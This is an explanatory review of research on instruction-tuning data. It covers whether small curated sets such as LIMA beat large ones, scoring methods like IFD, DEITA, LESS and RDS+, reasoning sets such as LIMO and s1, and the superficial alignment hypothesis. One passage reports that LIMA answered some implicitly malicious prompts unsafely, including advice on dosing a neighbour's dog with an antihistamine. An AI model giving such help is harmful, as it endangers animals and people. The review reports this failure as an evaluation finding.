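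The win over Alpaca is more solid, but LIMA had some advantages in the test. The researchers split into two groups, one writing training prompts and the other writing 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they admit to "significant contact between the groups" beforehand. Of the 50 test prompts they examined closely, 43 had a training example in a somewhat related format. Alpaca was also a weak opponent, since nobody had checked the responses it was trained on. The comparison shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 poor ones, but not that 1,000 are enough.

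### Diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues then tried to separate the reasons for this result, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of five responses to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6. These experiments used at least 2,000 examples instead of 1,000 because the smaller model trained more stably that way.

To test the effect of prompt diversity, the team compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 from wikiHow. Both sources had good answers, but every wikiHow prompt was a "how to" question. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. The sources also differ in other ways, as the team acknowledges. For example, wikiHow's responses are more than three times as long.

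To test the effect of data quality, the team trained one model on filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher. However, the filter selected for length and an impersonal style as well as for popularity. The grading scale also rewarded layout: a detailed and insightful but poorly organized response got a 5, while a 6 called for "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". The scale did not mention accuracy. Part of the half point may therefore have come from tidier formatting.

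To test the effect of quantity, the team trained on larger samples of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the size of the smallest, but the grades stayed flat. All the extra examples were of the same kind, so the experiment does not show whether adding new kinds of request would have helped.

Two smaller experiments suggest that it would. LIMA's training set had no multi-turn conversations, and in 6 out of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the user's request within three exchanges. The team added 30 conversations, ten written from scratch and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. LIMA was also unreliable when a prompt specified the answer's structure, until the team added six such examples. It could then write a marketing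 plan under the requested headings, although none of the six was a marketing plan. Both tests are tiny, but the effects are large and came from filling gaps in the data.

### Letting a model choose, or just choosing the longest

Writing and selecting examples by hand is slow. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. With GPT-4 as the judge, a LLaMA model trained on these examples beat one trained on the full set across four collections of prompts. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples, so the smaller size of the training set doesn't explain the improvement. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions of the filtered and full-data models on 160 prompts, and the filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

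More good data still helped. Models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples did worse than the one trained on all 9,000, and matching the original Alpaca took about 6,000.

The filter also had drawbacks. It removed 88% of the programming examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and the smaller AlpaGasus model showed no advantage over Alpaca in writing code. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 38.8%, compared with 40.9% for Alpaca. The gap was similar between the larger models.

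Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used a still simpler rule: they kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-2-7B tuned on this set won 46.3% of comparisons with the same model tuned on LIMA and lost 28.3%. It also beat the model tuned on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated highest. ChatGPT had given most of the longest responses a score of only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them. When the base model was Llama-2-13B, however, LIMA stayed ahead.

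Answer length alone does not explain why the judges preferred the longest-1,000 model. Zhao and colleagues used prompts to bring the lengths together, so that a model trained on all of Alpaca averaged 197 tokens per answer and the longest-1,000 model 184, and the judges still preferred the latter. Human raters, told to ignore length, also preferred it to the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 judgements. LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca ones, yet the models trained on the two sets write answers of similar length.

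Style explains more of it. The same team had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 long responses, asking it to keep the content but make changes such as adjusting the detail and adding bullet points. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, rose from 3.16% to 6.00%. GPT-3.5 may also have corrected some errors, but the instructions were the same and the dataset was no larger.

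The scores to beat were also low. On Llama-2-7B, LIMA and the full Alpaca set both scored 2.74%, so careful selection gave LIMA no advantage against a strong opponent. On Mistral-7B, a better base model, LIMA scored 6.76% and Alpaca 3.42%.

### The same data under different training settings

All these comparisons judge a dataset by the model it produces, but that model also depends on how it was trained. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA and on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples under 16 settings, combining two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers. The Alpaca examples came out ahead in at least five settings and LIMA in at least two, so a researcher who tried only one setting could have reported either result in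 good faith.

Training settings mattered more than the choice of dataset. With LIMA as the training data, one setting beat another on 146 of 180 test prompts and lost on 27. Training for 15 epochs generally worked better than training for three, yet most of the earlier studies that Moon and colleagues surveyed had trained Llama-2-7B for three. With a common batch size of 128, three epochs over 1,000 examples give only 24 updates. Many published rankings of small datasets may therefore compare models that had barely started to learn from the data.

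Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the best setting found for each, rather than concluding that the rankings are meaningless. At the best settings they tried, the longest Alpaca examples were arguably ahead of LIMA, as Zhao and colleagues had reported. The original LIMA comparison does not meet the standard Moon and colleagues recommend, because Zhou and colleagues describe choosing a checkpoint by hand for LIMA but mention nothing similar for the 65B Alpaca model.

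### Small sets for reasoning

In early 2025, two teams made the same kind of claim about competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the results don't depend on a judge's taste. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that existing models solved too easily, ending up with 817. For each problem, the team selected a long solution that includes checks of its own steps. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) narrowed 59,029 questions down to 1,000 by quality, difficulty and variety of subject, with reasoning traces written by Google's Gemini.

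Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers.

| Tuning data | Examples | Score in the LIMO paper | Score in the s1 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 16.5 | 26.7 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | – |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | – |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | – |
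| s1 pool, random selection | 1,000 | – | 36.7 |
| s1 pool, careful selection | 1,000 | – | 50.0 |
| s1 pool, everything | 59,000 | – | 53.3 |

These numbers are rough. In the first row, the two teams' scores for the same untuned model differ by ten points. They sampled answers differently, and each problem is worth 3.3 points. LIMO leads OpenThoughts by about two problems. The scores for the 1,000 selected s1 examples and the full pool differ by one problem, and Muennighoff and colleagues give a 95% interval for that difference that runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. But training on the small set took only 7 processor-hours instead of 394.

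It also matters that Alibaba had already instruction-tuned the starting model, so the 817 or 1,000 examples came on top of that training. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with less mathematics in its pretraining, on the same 817 examples, it reached only 10% on the AIME.

Some evidence suggests that the examples need not be carefully selected. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, sorted the AIME problems into four levels of difficulty and trained the same Qwen2.5 model on random samples of traces from DeepSeek-R1. About 500 long traces, from any branch of mathematics, raised accuracy on medium problems from around 10% to 90%. A specially assembled set did only about 1% better than a random one. Traces from Gemini worked less well, which may be why selection mattered so much in s1. The s1 team later switched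 to DeepSeek-R1 traces, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes. In one comparison in *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), unfiltered OpenThoughts examples gave a higher average score than LIMO's curated ones, 68.8% against 61.6%.

The examples don't have to be correct either. The s1 team graded the answers in its 1,000 examples and found only 53.6% correct. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model only on traces that ended in wrong answers. It did about as well as a model trained only on correct ones, and better on a science test (29.3% against 23.4%). They suggest that the wrong traces come from harder problems. A failed attempt at a problem can still demonstrate useful methods. We can infer little about factual data from this result, though, because a false birthplace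 teaches nothing useful.

The same study helps explain why small sets do so well. Kopiczko and colleagues trained models for 51,200 updates of one example each and varied how often the examples repeated. One pass through 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17% over three tests, while 32 passes through 1,600 examples gave 39%. Much of the difference came from unfinished responses, which have no final answer to mark. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their responses before the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Small sets usually get more passes than large ones, so some of their apparent advantage may come from repetition.

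### What a small set did not deliver

On the hard AIME problems, larger datasets again gave better results. Sun and colleagues found that models tuned on about 1,000 examples solved these problems around 25% of the time. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling added about the same amount, until it levelled off near 65%. These problems take many consecutive steps, and the models tuned on small sets made too many mistakes along the way. On one problem about a tetrahedron, LIMO was right in one attempt out of eight, while QwQ-32B, which was trained much more extensively, was right every time. None of the models solved the hardest problems. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter model, tuned on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on the whole AIME, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it.

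Researchers have kept looking for smaller sets. *LIMI* (2025) reports that training on 78 examples of agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, gave better results than training on 10,000 examples. In *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), a model trained on 5,000 selected mathematics examples matched one trained on 89,000. But developers of general-purpose models still use large sets. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) used mathematics and code training sets of up to 2.2 million examples, about the size of Dolci Think. An assistant has to handle far more kinds of requests than one competition contains, and LIMA needed new examples even for conversations and structured answers.

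LIMA was also weak on safety. With 13 refusals in its training data, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It responded unsafely most often when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog without visible side effects, it gave instructions for using an antihistamine. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could produce a weak answer more easily from LIMA than from a commercial product.

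The LIMA paper largely did not measure factual reliability. In one of its sample conversations, the model writes about Neil Armstrong taking his first step on the Moon. A few turns later, when the user asks for a fuller description of the landing, it describes Buzz Aldrin stepping out first, followed by Armstrong. A rater choosing the more helpful answer could easily miss the mistake.

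## How is data quality measured, and does it still beat quantity in large datasets?

Zhou and colleagues could read all 1,000 examples in LIMA, but Dolci Think has two million, which is too many for anyone to read. Developers with large pools therefore use a program to score every example and keep the highest-scoring ones. Researchers call these scores measures of "quality", but they capture quite different properties and often identify different examples as good.

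| Meaning of quality | Typical score | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A language model's rating of the answer, as in AlpaGasus | Errors that the rating model would also make |
| Difficulty | How little the instruction helps a model predict the response | Unknown facts look like difficult tasks |
| Diversity | Distance from the examples already selected | An unusual example may be a bad one |
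| Density of response text | Response tokens divided by prompt tokens | Long answers can be wrong |
| Fit | Whether training on the example would help this model with particular tasks | Abilities that the chosen tasks leave out |

### Difficulty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced a score called instruction-following difficulty (IFD). It compares the loss on a response with and without its instruction:

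$$\mathrm{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

Here $L(y \mid x)$ is the usual loss on response $y$ after instruction $x$, and $L(y)$ is the loss on the same response without the instruction. Dividing by $L(y)$ partly corrects for responses that are hard to predict whatever the instruction, for example because they contain rare words.

Li and colleagues sort the instructions into 100 clusters by similarity and train the base model for one epoch on ten examples from each, to give it a little practice in following instructions. They use this model to compute both losses for every example in the pool. They discard examples with a ratio above 1, because the instruction made the response harder to predict and the two probably don't belong together. They then keep the remaining examples with the highest ratios.

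The demonstration about the capital of France had a loss of 0.77. Suppose that without the question, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001, while the full stop and the end-of-turn token keep their earlier probabilities. The loss then rises to 2.84. Now suppose the question is about the birthplace of a minor surveyor about whom the model has learned nothing. The question still indicates that the answer is a town, so it raises the probability of the correct town from 0.0005 to 0.01.

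| Demonstration | Loss with the question | Loss without it | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.77 | 2.84 | 0.27 |
| Surveyor's birthplace | 2.07 | 3.07 | 0.67 |

The Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) score cannot distinguish an instruction that is hard to follow from a fact that the model never learned, so a developer who selects examples with high scores may increase the share of unknown facts in the training data. Li and colleagues assume that a model learned most of its knowledge in pretraining, which is safer to assume for common facts than for rare ones.

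In a comparison judged by three people, a LLaMA model trained on the 5% of Alpaca examples with the highest IFD beat the original Alpaca model on 49 of 100 prompts and lost on 26. But it scored 36.5% on the MMLU exam, compared with 41.7% for the original, a bigger drop than AlpaGasus had shown.

### Complexity, response quality and diversity

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduces DEITA, a method that scores the instruction and the response separately. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time, so they made versions of the examples that clearly differed.

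Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times, making it harder each time by adding constraints or reasoning steps. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions of each instruction in a single prompt. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict these complexity scores, so they could score a whole data pool without paying for ChatGPT. They trained another scorer in the same way on responses that ChatGPT had rewritten to be more helpful, detailed and creative.

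DEITA multiplies the two scores and goes through the pool from the highest product to the lowest. It adds an example only if the example's embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) is far enough from the embeddings of those already selected, and it stops at a set number of examples, usually 6,000.

The team also tested single scores on two pools. The better pool had 300,000 examples from the training data of strong open models, and the poorer one had 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN. The team measured the results on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10.

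| Rule for selecting 6,000 examples | Better pool | Poorer pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Longest response | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Selection mattered much more in the poorer pool, where there were more bad examples to avoid. In that pool, choosing the longest responses worked as well as using the trained quality scorer. IFD did terribly, probably because of FLAN's one-word answers. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* that IFD picks an unusually large share of FLAN examples.

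Small differences in these scores mean little. Random selection from the poorer pool scored 4.93 in one experiment but 4.34 in a separate experiment on diversity. That 0.59-point difference is larger than the 0.34 points gained by using the diversity filter, which raised the score from 4.34 to 4.68.

### Similarity to target examples

A developer who knows what the model is for can choose training examples that would help with that. *LESS* (2024) does this using gradients. The developer supplies a few examples of the target task, and the method selects training examples that would change the model's weights in a similar direction.

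1. Train the model briefly on a random part of the pool and save several checkpoints. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), which uses LESS for comparison, trains on 5% of the pool and saves four.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the loss on the target examples, and the weight update that the optimizer would make for each candidate.
3. Compress each of these to a few thousand numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between them.
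4. Score each candidate by how closely the two directions agree, and keep the highest scorers.

For a candidate $z$ and target examples $V$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z, V) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i \cos\big(g_i(V), \Gamma_i(z)\big)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the average learning rate around checkpoint $i$, $g_i(V)$ is the target gradient and $\Gamma_i(z)$ is the candidate's update, with its sign set to match the gradient's. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With only two weights, a target gradient of (3, 4) and a candidate's (4, 3) would have a cosine of 0.96, so a small training step on the candidate should also lower the loss on the target. A candidate with (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0 and make no difference.

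LESS finds similarities that shared words do not reveal. For a target question about whether a statement was true, it retrieved other tasks about judging statements, while a keyword search retrieved text that mentioned the NBA Finals. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of representing examples and found that only gradient-based similarities consistently predicted the tuned model's performance. Gradient methods often had the best average results for small selections, but their advantage shrank as the selections grew.

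Fit can also mean choosing examples of what a particular model does badly. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, put each example's nearest neighbour in the prompt as a solved example and measured the change in loss. They prioritised examples whose loss rose, which they took as a sign of weakness. Llama-2-7B trained on the top 1% of Alpaca (520 examples) beat the same model trained on the full dataset, but training on the top 15% worked better still.

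### A simple ratio

*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) tests whether much simpler scores predict how useful an example is. It compares total length, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, the rarity of the words in the response, and the response ratio (response tokens divided by prompt tokens).

For each score, they sorted the examples and split the list into three bins with about the same number of tokens, since bins with equal numbers of examples would have given some models much more text than others. They then trained a separate model on each bin, using two base models and 10% samples of Natural Instructions and FLAN, for 48 runs in all.

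The response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Models trained on the highest-ratio bin had the lowest perplexity on unseen examples. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) An LLM judge's scores showed the same trend, but the differences were small and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The experiments used only one random seed and covered only early training.

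Similarity in meaning looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle bin did best. That bin contained 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios. When the team removed those examples and sorted the rest again, the middle bin lost its advantage, but removing the examples with the greatest similarity in meaning hardly changed the results for response ratio.

In one high-ratio FLAN example, the prompt is a request for a positive restaurant review and the response is a whole review, while in a low-ratio one the prompt contains a long review and the response is the single word "positive". The median prompt was 44 tokens and the median response 24.5 in the high bin, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the other two bins combined. Going by these medians, responses made up about 36% of the text in the high bin and under 3% in the others. The model learns mainly from the response,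 so the high bin had perhaps fourteen times as much to learn from per token. On this reading, response ratio largely measures quantity. It may also be less useful for newer datasets in which nearly every response is long.

### Are hard examples good examples?

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, directly tested whether difficult examples help with other tasks. They put a candidate in the prompt as a solved example and measured how much this reduced the IFD of five related examples. They call this reduction the candidate's in-context influence.

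The paper's abstract reports a negative correlation between difficulty and influence, but the correlations in its body are positive, at 0.39 on a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers and 0.26 on WizardLM, a set of instructions that ChatGPT had made harder. Harder examples tended to be somewhat more influential, but this link almost disappeared at the top of the rankings. Of the hardest tenth of the Alpaca examples, 10.1% were also in the most influential tenth, about what chance would give. The figure for WizardLM was 14.4%.

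The paper also computes IFD from perplexities instead of losses, which can reverse a ranking. Under the original formula, an example with losses of 0.2 and 0.25 scores 0.80, and one with losses of 2.7 and 3.0 scores 0.90. With perplexities, they score 0.95 and 0.74.

Han and Huang then trained models on 10% of the data, selected by influence or by IFD. With Llama 3.1 8B on the Alpaca data, influence scored 1.215 and IFD 1.198, where 1 means a draw with the model trained on all the data. On WizardLM, IFD scored slightly higher. If two rankings with so little in common at the top produce equally good models, the exact choice of examples may not matter much. These comparisons did not include a model trained on a random 10%, which would have tested that.

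### Random selection from very large pools

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did include random selection as a baseline. It tested six methods on two pools: OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT. Each method selected 10,000 examples and was compared with five random sets of the same size. The table gives average scores over tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

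| Training data | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, WildChat | Qwen2 7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of five sets | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Best of the six methods | 53.5 | 59.6 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| Whole pool | 57.2 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

None of the methods did significantly better than random selection. The significance test used only a handful of scores, so it could easily have missed a small advantage, but a small advantage would hardly justify the effort. One method took about a week to select 50,000 examples, and the team gave up on another that would have needed over 2,000 hours on 40 processors. Differences of a point or two are also small compared with the effects that Moon and colleagues found from changing training settings.

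LESS was at a disadvantage here because it needs examples of a target task. Xia and colleagues wanted a general assistant, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool. Its poor results are therefore little evidence of how well it works with a well-defined target.

The other failures all happened because a score that favours one kind of example fills the selection with that kind when the pool is large and mixed. Selecting the examples with the highest loss, for instance, gave Llama 3 an average of 47.6 on OpenHermes. When the team grouped the pool into clusters and took high-loss examples from each, the average rose to 52.5, about the same as random selection, which keeps the pool's variety without any extra step.

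The table supports the paper's subtitle, *Random Selection is Almost All You Need*, only as a claim about selection methods, since Llama 3 scored three points higher when trained on all of OpenHermes than on the best random set. Xia and colleagues also found that taking the longest examples from each cluster raised Llama 3 to 56.2 but did not improve Qwen2. They fixed the number of examples, not the number of tokens, so the longer examples also meant more training text.

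### Selection at scale that works

Ivison and colleagues found a selection method that does improve with a larger pool. They built a pool of 5.8 million examples from the Tülu 2 source datasets, without the original downsampling, and drew a smaller pool of 200,000. From each pool, they selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests and trained Llama 2 7B on them. The figures are averages over the tests.

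| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ feeds every candidate and a few dozen or a few hundred target examples through the model, then averages the activations in its last layer to represent each text as a single list of numbers. It goes through the target examples in turn, adding the most similar candidate not yet selected for each one, until the selection is full. This prevents one kind of example from filling the whole selection.

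When RDS+ selected 326,000 examples for all seven tests together, the trained model averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the official human-curated Tülu 2 mixture and 47.5 for balanced random selection. It also matched the result of training on all 5.8 million examples. Results varied widely between tests, and data that is high quality for chat can evidently be very poor for reading comprehension. IFD beat random selection by 57.4 to 43.2 on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, but scored 17.0 against random selection's 87.9 on SQuAD, which asks questions about a supplied passage.

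RDS+ benefited from target examples that resembled the tests. When Ivison and colleagues instead used prompts from Arena Hard, a separate chat benchmark, as targets, RDS+ still did well on the Tülu 2 pool (50.4). On the Tülu 3 pool, with Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 selected examples, RDS+ scored 76.1 with targets that resembled the tests but 67.3 with Arena Hard targets, far below the 74.7 for balanced random selection. Random selection also beat the official Tülu 3 mixture, which came from the same sources and scored 73.3 on these seven tests.

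Later work also finds that well-chosen subsets can beat whole pools, usually by a little. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) selected 70,000 examples from two million, and training on them scored 0.7 points above training on the full set and 1.4 above RDS+. In *InstructDiff* (2026), a model trained on a selected tenth of 100,000 mathematics examples scored 29.8, compared with 27.9 for a random tenth and 27.2 for the full set. The gains grow with the amount of bad data. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports its largest advantage over full training, 4.9 points, on a noisy pool of reasoning examples.

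Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, studied what makes a subset of training data effective. They drew 36 sets of 20,000 examples from a pool of two million, varying how many topics each set covered and how much the model could learn from a typical example. These two properties explained over 70% of the variation in loss on unseen examples. Because all the sets were the same size, we can't tell from this result how many extra examples would make up for narrower coverage.

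### When selection pays for itself

Scoring a pool takes computing power that could go into training. Ivison and colleagues estimate that reading a token costs a model about a third as much as training on it. If a developer scores $P$ examples with one reading each and trains on $n$ of them for $E$ epochs, and if all examples are equally long and the same model does both jobs, then

$$\frac{\text{cost of scoring}}{\text{cost of training}} = \frac{P}{3En}$$

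Selecting 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million takes about 97 times as much compute as training on those 10,000 for two epochs. The same compute would be enough to train on almost a million random examples. Selecting 326,000 takes only about three times as much compute as the training, and this is roughly where Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ began to beat random selection for the same total compute. Most papers on selection test it by choosing a few thousand examples, where the compute it needs is hardest to justify.

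In Ivison and colleagues' setup, scoring the pool with LESS would have taken about nine times as much compute as with RDS+, because LESS needed three gradient computations per example, each requiring about as much compute as a training step. A developer can reduce the compute by scoring with a smaller model, which worked nearly as well for RDS+, or by reusing the scores in several projects.

### Where more data helps

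Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, trained the base version of Qwen 3 4B on two datasets, the Tülu 3 mixture and a set of 3,468 English examples from OpenAssistant. The Tülu 3 mixture has about 270 times as many examples.

| Test | Tülu 3 | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming, ten attempts) | 89.3 | 83.8 |
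| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.9 | 54.4 |
| WildHalu (claims that evidence supports) | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Biographies (claims that evidence supports) | 34.4% | 36.0% |

The largest gain was on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions about things like length and format. The two datasets also differ in more than size, and Tülu 3 contains many examples written for this skill, so the comparison cannot show that the number of examples caused the gain. Comparisons within a single pool are better evidence. In all four of Han and Huang's settings, training on the full dataset beat every selected 10% subset on IFEval, even though the selected subsets did better on most other tests. In Xia and colleagues' results, the whole pool also beat all five random sets on IFEval's strict measure, for both models and both pools.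 The full datasets also gave the models many more updates, which may explain part of the gain.

More data did not help Qwen with school mathematics. The 2.9-point gap in Becker and colleagues' table may be partly chance, but Xia and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2, which scored 80.1 on GSM8K after training on all of OpenHermes and between 81.7 and 83.5 after training on 10,000 random examples. Llama 3, however, scored 73.2 with the whole pool and between 53.9 and 59.7 with the random sets. Before any tuning, Qwen2 had scored 72.4 and Llama 3 only 55.1, so extra mathematics examples helped the model that was weaker at mathematics. Training on all of WildChat, which consists of ordinary chats, raised Llama 3's score only to 56.9.

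Factual accuracy hardly changed. For WildHalu, the models described 500 people, places and other subjects. For the biographies, they wrote about 500 people with Wikipedia pages. Most of the claims in the biographies lacked support, whichever dataset the model had trained on. The Tülu 3 model made about half as many claims per biography as the OpenAssistant model, but a similar share of them were wrong.

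### When quality outweighs quantity

Quality matters more than quantity when a pool contains many bad or repetitive examples and the model already has the skills the developer wants. A few thousand good examples can then be enough to teach the model how to answer. Elaborate selection is worth the effort when the developer also has a clear target and plans to train on hundreds of thousands of examples from a much larger pool. Without a clear target, random selection from a varied pool is hard to outperform, and removing very short responses may be the most useful simple filter.

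Quantity matters more when the extra examples teach something the base model does badly, as with Llama 3 and mathematics, or when the model has to follow many kinds of precise instruction. Training on more data, or on data with higher quality scores, does not reliably make a model more truthful, because most scores don't measure whether an answer is true and none reliably separates facts the model has already learned from those it has not.

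## Does instruction tuning teach a model new things or bring out what it already holds?

More tuning data improved Llama 3's mathematics but hardly changed the accuracy of Qwen's biographies. That would make sense if a model gets nearly all its facts from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis makes a broader claim, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment (instruction tuning and preference training together) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Raw text contains quarrels, exam papers and advertisements as well as helpful answers, and on this view tuning teaches the model to write like the helpful answers.

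The hypothesis combines three claims: that knowledge comes from pretraining, that abilities come from pretraining, and that tuning selects a format. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a model could learn all its facts in pretraining and still learn to solve equations from demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues also inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for tuning. LIMA mainly tested this inference, mostly by asking people which answers they preferred.

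### Comparing a model before and after tuning

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined token by token how tuning changes a model's output. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

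For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the token the chat model chose was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Results were similar for two other pairs in which the tuned model had gone through SFT but not preference training. The tokens whose ranking changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings. In one answer, the key word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's size were the base model's first choices.

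The method makes the two models look more alike than they are when each writes alone, because the base model always continued from the tuned model's words. A single token can change the rest of an answer, as when it starts with "Sorry" rather than "Here". If 8% of the tokens in a 250-token answer have shifted, there are 20 places where the base model would probably have written something different. The two models can also agree on an answer that is false.

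If tuning mainly supplies a good opening and a style, a prompt should be able to do the same. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three worked examples. The example answers restate the question in a friendly way, use a numbered list where appropriate, and end with a summary. Language models then scored the answers produced with this prompt from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including factuality.

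| Model | Factuality | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, simple template | 3.14 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain worked examples | 3.56 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.16 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.26 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.29 | 4.44 |

With the URIAL prompt, Llama performed nearly as well as its official chat version, and Mistral performed better than its own. The prompt changed no weights, so nearly all the facts in these answers must have come from pretraining. However, the factuality score may have risen from 3.56 to 4.16 partly because the judge gave higher marks to tidy, confident writing. The open models remained weak at mathematics and coding with either URIAL or tuning, and Lin and colleagues thought these skills might still need tuning.

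In one case, tuning seems to have made a model forget a fact. Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that it had not.

### Tuning on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned two base models on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank, so the models could not learn which response belongs to which instruction. In other runs, they kept the instructions but used data for only one narrow task. An LLM judge compared each tuned model with the same base model tuned on LIMA in the ordinary way. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

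| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

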